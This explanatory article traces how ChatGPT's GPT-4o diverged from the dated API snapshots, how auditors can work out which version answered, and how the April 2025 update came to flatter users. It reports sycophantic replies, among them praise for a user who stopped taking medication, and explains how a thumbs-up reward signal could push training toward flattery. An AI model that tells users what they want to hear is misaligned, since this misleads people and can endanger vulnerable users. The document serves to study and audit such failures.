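# ChatGPT's GPT-4o and the dated GPT-4o API snapshots: how they diverged and how to audit them

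## Why one name, GPT-4o, covered several models

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model handles images and sound as well as text. When Glover (2024) introduced it to general readers in *What Is GPT-4o?*, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and other companies could also build it into their own software. For most of the period until February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model in ChatGPT differed from the ones available to developers. OpenAI kept changing the ChatGPT version, while the separate versions it sold to developers stayed fixed.

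This difference can make test results misleading. A researcher who reports that "GPT-4o" does or doesn't flatter its users may have tested a version that no ChatGPT user was talking to that month. For several days in April 2025, for example, ChatGPT ran on an update that agreed with users and praised them excessively, and none of the dated API snapshots contained that update.

### The app and the API

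ChatGPT is a website and app where the general public can type messages to a model and read its replies. OpenAI counted 200 million weekly users in August 2024, according to Willison (2024), *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*. By December 2026 the count had passed 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

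The API (application programming interface) is for people who write software. A program sends OpenAI's servers some text and the name of a model, and receives text in return. A travel company might use it to run a booking assistant, and its customers may never learn which model is answering them. Researchers also like the API because a short script can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, developers pay for API use separately from any ChatGPT subscription, and the charge depends largely on the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* equates 128,000 tokens to about 96,000 words.

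### What shapes a reply

A model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes this stage as giving a model its general grasp of language, before developers adapt it with a much smaller set of examples. Pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge but does little to make it behave like an assistant.

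Post-training does that, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI first fine-tunes the pre-trained model on a broad set of answers written by people or earlier models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts. OpenAI scores the responses on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI's choice and weighting of these signals determine much of the manner that users notice, such as how warm the model is, how long its answers are, and how readily it contradicts them. Two models with the same pre-training can therefore have rather different personalities.

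The system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI writes the one in ChatGPT, while developers who use the API write their own or leave it out. Changing it requires no training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions on May 12, 2025 so that ChatGPT would call its image generator more reliably, and in January 2026 it used the same method to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. A user who notices that ChatGPT has become chattier can't tell whether the model changed or only its instructions.

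Sycophancy can enter through either. It means agreeing with, praising or validating the user too much, though researchers measure it in different ways. OpenAI's description of the April 2025 update also included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Post-training is an obvious source of sycophancy, because people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

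### Four labels for GPT-4o

The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a *dated snapshot*, a fixed version of a model whose name contains a date. A program that requested it in December 2024 and again a year later should have reached the same model both times. OpenAI offers snapshots for this purpose, and *GPT-4o*, its reference page for developers, lists three, from May, August and November 2024.

A *moving alias* is an API name whose underlying model the provider replaces over time. OpenAI introduced chatgpt-4o-latest on August 15, 2024, and that day's entry in its *Changelog* said the name would point to the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. When OpenAI swapped the model, a developer's program kept requesting the same name but began to receive different answers. Developers could then no longer request the earlier version, because OpenAI's reference page for the alias, *ChatGPT-4o*, offers no dated names.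 In March 2025 OpenAI misleadingly called its new ChatGPT version "the newest snapshot of chatgpt-4o-latest", although developers could not lock that snapshot in.

The reference page also fell out of date. It lists the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, but OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it had extended the training data of ChatGPT's GPT-4o to June 2024. The page's cutoff for the alias is therefore eight months too early.

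"GPT-4o" in the ChatGPT menu was the *consumer variant*, the version a provider tunes for and serves in its own app. Users who chose it got whatever model OpenAI was serving under that label that day, along with OpenAI's system prompt and app features such as memory of earlier conversations.

In the API, the undated name gpt-4o pointed to a dated snapshot. It is the label most likely to mislead, because a developer might reasonably have expected it to point to ChatGPT's current model. Schmalbach's *OpenAI Forks GPT-4 into Separate ChatGPT and API Models* found that in August 2024 it pointed to the May 2024 version. It later moved to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and stayed there. One participant in the developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* recalled that the move came about a month after that snapshot's release. The same participant guessed that OpenAI had passed over the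 November snapshot because it was "more chatgpt-like" and lacked a feature that some programs relied on. This guess fits how OpenAI described the two kinds of model. A study from the summer of 2025 that used the API and names its model only as "gpt-4o" therefore most probably tested the August 2024 snapshot.

The ChatGPT and API versions of GPT-4o came close to matching once, on November 20, 2024, when OpenAI updated the model for paying ChatGPT users and released gpt-4o-2024-11-20 to developers. OpenAI did not say in either announcement that the two were identical, and it changed ChatGPT's version again in January 2025.

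### Why OpenAI kept two tracks

A change in a model's replies that wouldn't bother a chat user can break software. Suppose a program uses a model to read invoices and return the total in a set format. If an update makes the model friendlier and it starts opening with a cheerful sentence, the program may fail on every invoice. Developers therefore want a model that doesn't change. They also want features that chat users never see, such as function calling, in which the model returns a request for the program to carry out an action, and structured outputs, which hold the reply to a format the developer has specified. OpenAI supported both on regular GPT-4o and neither on chatgpt-4o-latest.

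Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI made the same distinction when the alias came out, in a post that a user quoted in the forum thread *New model chatgpt-4o-latest out on the API*. Pokrass called the alias "chat-optimized" and the August 2024 snapshot "optimized for api usage", and generally recommended the snapshot. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, considered the alias "risky to build software against" because it often changed without warning.

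A chatbot for the general public is under the opposite pressure. OpenAI tests candidate updates on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the product. By May 2025, this process had led to five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Users' reactions could strongly influence the decision to release an update. In its notice for the August 2024 update, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" the new version, but admitted that it could not specify exactly how the responses differed. That explanation may be good enough for a chat app, but developers can do very little with it.

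These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted one model that changed and others that stayed fixed, but not why it left most ChatGPT versions without a dated copy that outsiders could examine later. OpenAI evidently saw some value in such copies, since in March 2025 it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Yet its list of GPT-4o snapshots ends at November 2024. Each additional version presumably costs money to keep running, and few developers would have paid for a superseded chat model.

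The two tracks also ended on different schedules. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, including chat ones. It announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest on November 18, 2025 and shut it down on February 17, 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The oldest dated snapshot, from May 2024, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. After the February shutdown, it was no longer possible to repeat an old test on the consumer variant, but the same test could still be run on a dated snapshot for months.

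### OpenAI's advice and its prices

OpenAI's guidance on which name to use has hardly changed since 2024. When it launched chatgpt-4o-latest, it recommended gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for most API work and offered the alias to developers who wanted to try its newest chat improvements, the technology news site Neowin reported. When OpenAI updated the current alias, chat-latest, on November 24, 2026, its *Changelog* recommended the GPT-6.2 family for production use and chat-latest for testing chat improvements. The alias no longer lacks function calling and structured outputs, which OpenAI's *chat-latest* lists as supported features, but the model behind the name still keeps changing.

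This advice is for developers. Someone who wants to know what the public is getting has reason to test the name that OpenAI discourages developers from using.

In early 2025, the chatgpt-4o-latest alias cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison, compared with $2.50 and $10 for regular GPT-4o. The difference is small for an audit. A thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would have cost $10 through the alias and $6.25 through regular GPT-4o. For a test a hundred times as large, the difference would have been $375.

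### Which kind of audit each name allows

The three-layered approach that Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023 helps clarify what is being tested under each name. A *governance audit* examines the company's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A *model audit* examines a language model's capabilities and limitations after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular use. An *application audit* examines whether a product built on the model has a purpose that is legal and suits the model, and how the product affects its users. Findings at one layer are meant to inform the others. For instance, a weakness found in a model audit becomes something to check in the product.

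A test of gpt-4o-2024-11-20 belongs to the model layer, though the fit is imperfect. The snapshot had already been through post-training, so it was further developed than the models Mökander and colleagues had in mind. They also wanted model auditors to have roughly the same access as the model's developers, including its parameters and training data, whereas an API customer sees only inputs and outputs. "GPT-4o" in the ChatGPT menu belongs to the application layer, because users got the model together with everything OpenAI had put around it.

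Testing the alias chatgpt-4o-latest leaves out the app, so it is a model-level audit, but of the consumer variant. The results can support claims about how ChatGPT's model behaved without the app's instructions, but only for the period when OpenAI kept that version behind the alias. Prompting a model under any of these names cannot reveal the governance layer, including who decides that an OpenAI update is ready and on what evidence.

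Sycophancy probably needs auditing at the application layer more than most faults do. Mökander and colleagues don't discuss sycophancy, but they say application audits should cover harms that arise between people and machines and depend heavily on context. Agreeing with a user's decision to stop taking a medicine may be harmful in a way that agreeing with their choice of curtains is not, and the app's memory of what they said last week could change the reply.

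They also argue that auditing must include some continuous checking after release, because some models show unexpected abilities or keep learning from new data. They call a one-off or periodic check a "snapshot audit", which is unrelated to a dated API snapshot. For ChatGPT, a simpler reason to keep checking is that OpenAI replaces the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers probed successive versions of GPT-4o for risks, in 45 languages, from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI then announced a new GPT-4o in ChatGPT on August 12.

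## Working out which GPT-4o was served, and when

No single OpenAI page gives the full history of GPT-4o. To work out which version produced a particular reply, an auditor has to combine four kinds of record, all of which have gaps: the ChatGPT model release notes, the API changelog, the shutdown dates on the deprecations page, and OpenAI's announcements in blog posts, emails and social media.

### What each record leaves out

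OpenAI's release notes are the main source for the consumer variant. They give a date for each update and a few lines on what changed, but no version number. The oldest entry is from July 18, 2024, so they don't cover GPT-4o's first two months. They also omit some changes. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a new version of another model, o4-mini, which it had added to ChatGPT less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for when that version was added.

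A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that a model stayed the same. The notes list no further change to the GPT-4o model between the reversal of April 29, 2025, and the model's retirement nine and a half months later, only the change to its system instructions in May. OpenAI may well have left the model alone, but we can't confirm that from the notes.

The API changelog is good on dated snapshots but nearly useless for the chatgpt-4o-latest alias. It records the alias's launch but none of the later changes to the model behind it. On the day of the March 2025 update, Willison (2025) wrote that the changelog would have been a better place to announce it, and that the latest entry was a week old. OpenAI didn't add the update afterwards, and the entries skip from March 20 to April 14.

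The changelog entry for April 30, 2025, the day after OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update, is unrelated to GPT-4o. Some copies of the changelog show only the date, but in a fuller copy the entry announces budget alerts and limits on automatic payments.

OpenAI has kept better records for other models. In January 2026, it pointed the name of a voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, to a newer version. In the changelog, it gave the new version's date and a dated name for developers who still needed the old version. If OpenAI had done the same for each change to chatgpt-4o-latest, most of the questions in this section would have answers.

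The deprecations page lists when OpenAI announced each closure and when it took effect. Auditors need this page for the alias because the changelog has no entry for the retirement notice of November 18, 2025. The release notes are misleading. In them, OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT and added that there were no changes in the API "at this time", although the alias was due to close 19 days later. Someone who read only the release notes would have expected to keep testing ChatGPT's version through the API.

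Company announcements are often the best guide to timing, but they can be vague about the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the April 25 update by saying it "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* (2025). After reversing the update, OpenAI told users they had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". The statement didn't specify which version, though the March 27 version is the obvious candidate.

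### The two tracks side by side

The table combines the release notes with the changelog. In the last column, "implied" means that the only evidence for the link is OpenAI's general description of the alias at its launch.

| Date | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o in the API | Link to chatgpt-4o-latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Before the release notes begin | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Alias not yet launched |
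| August 6, 2024 | No entry | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Alias not yet launched |
| August 12, 2024 | Update that users "tend to prefer" | No entry | Implied |
| August 15, 2024 | No entry | chatgpt-4o-latest | Alias launched |
| September 3, 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | No entry | Implied |
| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing and better work with files, for paid plans | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Implied |
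| January 29, 2025 | Newer training data, better image understanding, more emojis | No entry | Implied |
| March 27, 2025 | Better coding and instruction-following, fewer emojis | No entry | Explicit |
| April 25, 2025 | Changes to memory, problem-solving and manner | No entry | Implied |
| April 29, 2025 | Reversal of the April 25 update because of sycophancy | No entry | Implied |

Only the March 27 update has an explicit link to the alias. For the others, it's reasonable to assume that OpenAI changed the alias at about the same time, but the records don't give a day. The assumption is weakest around April 25, because that update lasted only a few days, so even a short delay would matter.

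The list may not be complete either. It contains six updates before the reversal, but in May 2025 OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. One of the six was probably too small or too technical to be counted, though OpenAI didn't identify the five.

On October 3, 2024, OpenAI also released a beta called "GPT-4o with canvas" to some paying users. Canvas was a space for editing a document alongside the chat, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to decide when to open it and how to edit the text. A tester who chose the beta that autumn may therefore have used a different model from the ordinary GPT-4o listed in the same menu.

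### When the date isn't enough

Two people using ChatGPT on the same day could get different versions. The November 2024 update went to paid plans, and the release notes don't give a date for free users. A free user's conversation from December 2024 might come from either the September version or the November one. The alias is also ambiguous, because OpenAI's description of it doesn't specify which plan's model it followed.

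The April reversal also reached free and paying users at different times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported Altman's announcement that free users had the old version back overnight and that paying users would get it later on April 29. A screenshot of a very flattering reply from that morning could therefore show the April 25 update if it came from a paying user, but probably shows the restored version if it came from a free user.

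The largest gap in the release notes is in August 2025. The notes mention neither the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT nor its return, and their GPT-5 entry has no date. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After complaints, Altman promised to restore it for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users, as Willison (2025) recorded at the time. The API was unaffected. Any claim about GPT-4o in ChatGPT after that month applies only to paying users.

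Users who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. From May 14, 2025, free users who reached their GPT-4o limit got GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model. In October 2025 OpenAI said that when parts of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT's router, which decides which model answers a message, would send those parts to GPT-5 Instant. This applied if the user had chosen a model without extended reasoning, which would include GPT-4o. The rerouting seriously complicates research on sycophancy, because an auditor is quite likely to write test messages from a distressed user. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so a tester could have checked.

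The content of a reply can sometimes help to date it. The January 2025 update moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. If a reply shows detailed knowledge of events in spring 2024, and the app hadn't searched the web, it probably came from the January version or a later one. This test can't separate the January, March and April 2025 versions, which an auditor would most like to tell apart.

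### The dated model that OpenAI promised

On March 27, 2025, OpenAI promised to release a dated model within weeks. That model would have given researchers a fixed copy of something close to ChatGPT's model that spring, and a baseline to compare with the faulty update a month later.

OpenAI released no dated GPT-4o text model after making the promise. On June 3, 2025, it released new dated versions of GPT-4o for audio and live speech. A web-search version, gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11, has a 2025 date in its name, but OpenAI had announced it two weeks before the promise. In November 2026, OpenAI listed the GPT-4o text models it was about to retire, and the list included only the August and November 2024 snapshots.

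OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, 18 days after the promise. It came with a dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and was strongest in coding and following instructions, two of the main areas the March update had improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API, and that OpenAI had gradually built "many of the improvements" into the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The post didn't mention the promised dated model. Latent Space's *GPT 4.1*, a podcast episode with two members of OpenAI's staff, presented the release as "the natural update for 4o".

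GPT-4.1 more or less fulfilled the promise for developers who wanted better code. In OpenAI's tests, it solved 54.6% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 33.2% for gpt-4o-2024-11-20. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, GPT-4.1 scored 87.4% and the older model scored 81.0%. But OpenAI published no comparison with the March version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these results how similar GPT-4.1 was to the model the public was using.

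GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were probably built on the same pre-trained model. A forum discussion, *4.1 is also based on the same base model as 4o*, cites an interview in which Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said that the standard GPT-4.1 reused an older pre-trained model and changed the later stages of training. Participants noted that she didn't name the older model. The discussion also quotes an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each showed an increased preference for a particular animal after training on numbers that the other had generated. The researchers linked this result to the models' common starting point. One participant suggested that later versions of GPT-4o might have moved to GPT-4.1's base without an announcement, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the release notes.

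But a shared base isn't enough for a study of sycophancy, because post-training is where GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT's GPT-4o are most likely to have differed. OpenAI offered them as separate products. On May 14, 2025, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT's menu for paying users and recommended it mainly for coding. Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* (2025) had already interpreted GPT-4.1's April release as a step towards using different models in the app and the API.

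OpenAI delivered some of the promised improvements in GPT-4.1, but it never released a dated snapshot of the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT in March 2025. Auditors can't substitute a test of GPT-4.1 for a test of that model.

### What has closed, and what can no longer be rerun

OpenAI has been closing the routes to GPT-4o one at a time for almost a year, and two are still open in early December 2026.

| Route to GPT-4o | Notice given | Closing date |
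|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for organisations | Not stated | April 3, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

VentureBeat (2025), reporting on OpenAI's email to API customers, gave February 16 as the alias's last date. Months after the closure, the deprecations page still listed February 17, so that is the safer date to use. The difference might come from a time zone, or February 16 might be the last day of access and February 17 the first day without it.

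According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files. This was the last way to use GPT-4o in the app, though few outside researchers would have had access. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued after that date, but OpenAI described the models behind them as different from the text GPT-4o, though built on a similar base.

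In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but ordinary users got 15 days. For the last two dated snapshots, OpenAI gave three months' notice instead of the usual minimum of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason on its deprecations page.

Each update to the consumer variant made the previous version unavailable, so the retirements of 2026 removed only the last one. A researcher who doubts a published result from chatgpt-4o-latest can now re-examine the model's replies if the original team saved them, but can't send the model new prompts.

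Studies that used the August or November 2024 snapshot can be repeated until January 14, 2027. The same deadline applies to studies that used the name "gpt-4o" without a date, since that name pointed to the August snapshot. GPT-4.1 is due to close on the same day. Anyone who may need these models as a baseline should run the tests before then and save the prompts, settings and full replies. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a closure, but they would have to arrange it with the sales team.

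### The aliases since GPT-5

After GPT-4o, OpenAI continued to offer developers ChatGPT's chat models under moving aliases. Until May 2026, it gave each generation its own name.

| Alias | Launch in the changelog | Recorded changes of model | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat-latest | No entry | None | July 23, 2026 |
| gpt-5.1-chat-latest | November 13, 2025 | None | July 23, 2026 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | December 11, 2025 | February 10, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
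| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | March 3, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
| chat-latest | May 5, 2026 | May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026 | None announced |

OpenAI didn't close one numbered name when it launched the next, so from March to July 2026 auditors could send the same questions to four generations of chat model. The numbered names were less convenient for developers. OpenAI had recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, and then closed it five months after closing the old alias.

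With chat-latest, OpenAI returned to using a single name, as it had with GPT-4o. The changes have come three to nine weeks apart. OpenAI's reference page lists chat-latest itself as the only snapshot, so developers again have no dated version to return to.

The changelog has improved since 2025 because OpenAI now records when it changes the chat-latest alias, but the entries don't name the model behind it. Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows* identified the model at the May launch as GPT-5.5 Instant. The release notes have a matching update for May 28, but none for OpenAI's changes on June 24 and August 6.

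OpenAI has also changed its description of what chat-latest follows. In June 2026 it described this as the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT. In August it changed the description to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October it added Business and Enterprise users. The new description doesn't mention free users, and OpenAI didn't include them when it began to introduce GPT-5.6 Sol to paid plans in July. By DoNews' figures for December 2026, about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays, so a test of chat-latest may involve a model that most users never see.

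## How the April 2025 update passed review and reached ChatGPT users

The update of April 25, 2025 is the best-documented change OpenAI made to ChatGPT's GPT-4o. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much longer one on May 2. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had recognised the sycophancy before the launch.

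### What users saw

Users began posting screenshots almost at once. CNN (2025) reported that one user had made up a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT replied that the user had made a "clear choice" to value the toaster more, and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing."

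Another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you", and said it honoured their journey. Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, covered what appears to be the same exchange. OpenAI declined to comment on the exchange.

Willison picked out a Reddit post about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the post's title, advised the user to put $30,000 into the business.

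These examples show what the model could do, but not how often. At least two of the users were probably trying to provoke a ridiculous answer. A screenshot also leaves out context that may have shaped the reply, such as the user's custom instructions or what ChatGPT remembered about them.

A journalist's experience is better evidence of what happened in ordinary use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", and Goldman began to wonder whether it would ever admit that an idea was second-rate. It's much harder to tell that praise for a plausible outline is worthless than to see that the toaster reply is absurd.

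Readers could have predicted little of this from OpenAI's April 25 release note. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". These changes were supposed to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards "productive outcomes". OpenAI didn't mention that it had changed how it used user feedback in training.

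On May 2, OpenAI said it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and admitted that the release note had too little information. The note's wording therefore seems to reflect a bad forecast rather than an attempt to hide a known fault. But some OpenAI staff had already complained about the model's manner.

### What changed in training

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update from many small adjustments to post-training. It often tests the adjustments separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model for launch. The candidate improvements for the April update included better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined.

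The most important adjustment was probably a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight it lost.

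During reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI needs some way to score them. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) inferred that the company had trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one, whereas a thumb rates a single answer. Lambert thought the resulting score was probably too easy to "over-optimize against", meaning that ChatGPT's model could learn to raise the score without giving better answers. OpenAI's account is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

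Lambert also quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With ChatGPT's feedback buttons, a user who has just described their business plan also rates the verdict on it, and that user has more reason to enjoy praise than a stranger would.

Earlier research had found a similar bias even on questions with a right answer. In a 2023 Anthropic study using 266 common misconceptions, models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception over a more accurate one (described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

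It isn't clear whether OpenAI was using the thumbs data for the first time. Willison (2025) was surprised that this use seemed to be new, since the company had collected the ratings for a couple of years. In its first explanation, though, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it normally shapes a model. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings indirectly, for example to select training examples, and only turned them into a reward signal in April. If so, earlier versions might have had a milder form of the same fault.

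Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Lambert pointed out that this is hard to test. ChatGPT's answers may draw on saved facts, custom instructions and earlier conversations, so OpenAI would have to invent many users with different histories.

OpenAI published this diagnosis four days after it began the rollback and hedged it throughout with words such as "may" and "likely". Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more simply that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the thumbs-signal explanation but doesn't show how much the other adjustments contributed.

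### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its real scores or weights.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and the model writes two possible replies. The candid reply explains why the plan will lose money. It scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user feedback. The total reward is a weighted average, in which feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*:

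Candid reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.3*w*, which happens once *w* is more than one third.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
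| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Flattering |

Raising the weight from just below one third to just above it switches training from pushing the model towards candour to pushing it towards flattery. A small change in the weights can therefore make the model more flattering even if nobody intended that.

Two adjustments can look fine separately and cause trouble together. In the same example, suppose one team adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.2. Another team adds a second signal with the same weight, and on it the candid reply again scores 0.5 and the flattering reply 0.9. If OpenAI tests either adjustment alone, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the new signals have a combined weight of 0.4, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

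In real training, the scores differ from prompt to prompt. On a mathematics problem, users may prefer the correct answer, so giving their feedback extra weight would do little harm. This could be one reason a model gets worse at judging business plans while its mathematics test scores stay high.

The example also covers only the choice of rewards. The general method behind this kind of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that when RLHF increases sycophancy, it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward, the algorithm that optimises it or an interaction between them.

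### What the four kinds of review found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They then picked the handful with the best results on tests of intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of these, called HH internally, became the update.

The *offline evaluations*, sets of test questions that OpenAI runs without involving users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy specifically. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't part of the launch process.

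This gap is hard to excuse because OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also noted that Anthropic had developed a way to test for sycophancy in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

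OpenAI's *safety evaluations* could block a launch, but most of the blocking tests concerned malicious users trying to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It didn't publish the April update's safety results, though HH must have scored well to remain among the final candidates.

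In the exchange about medication, the user announced a decision and ChatGPT congratulated them. The user wasn't malicious and hadn't asked for dangerous information, so a test that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests wouldn't catch this behavior. A test that asks a health question in a neutral tone might not catch it either.

OpenAI usually runs an *A/B test*, which measures ratings and usage among a small share of users. Participants in the test of this update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

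OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model was better, but the A/B test wasn't independent of the training. The company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings to judge it, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the test. Picking the most popular of several candidates probably made the problem worse, because users' approval then influenced the choice of model as well as its training.

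Hands-on checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were the only part of the review that produced a warning. In these checks, experienced model designers talk to each new version and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec. Some testers reported that the April model felt slightly off.

The accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The phrase might mean that no tester raised sycophancy, or that OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* took it the second way and said OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style.

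Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a much more specific warning came before the decision to launch. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true, since the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI publicly described the warning as vaguer than it was. Three people gave the same detail, which is fairly good evidence, although they spoke months afterwards, when they knew how the update had turned out.

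### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

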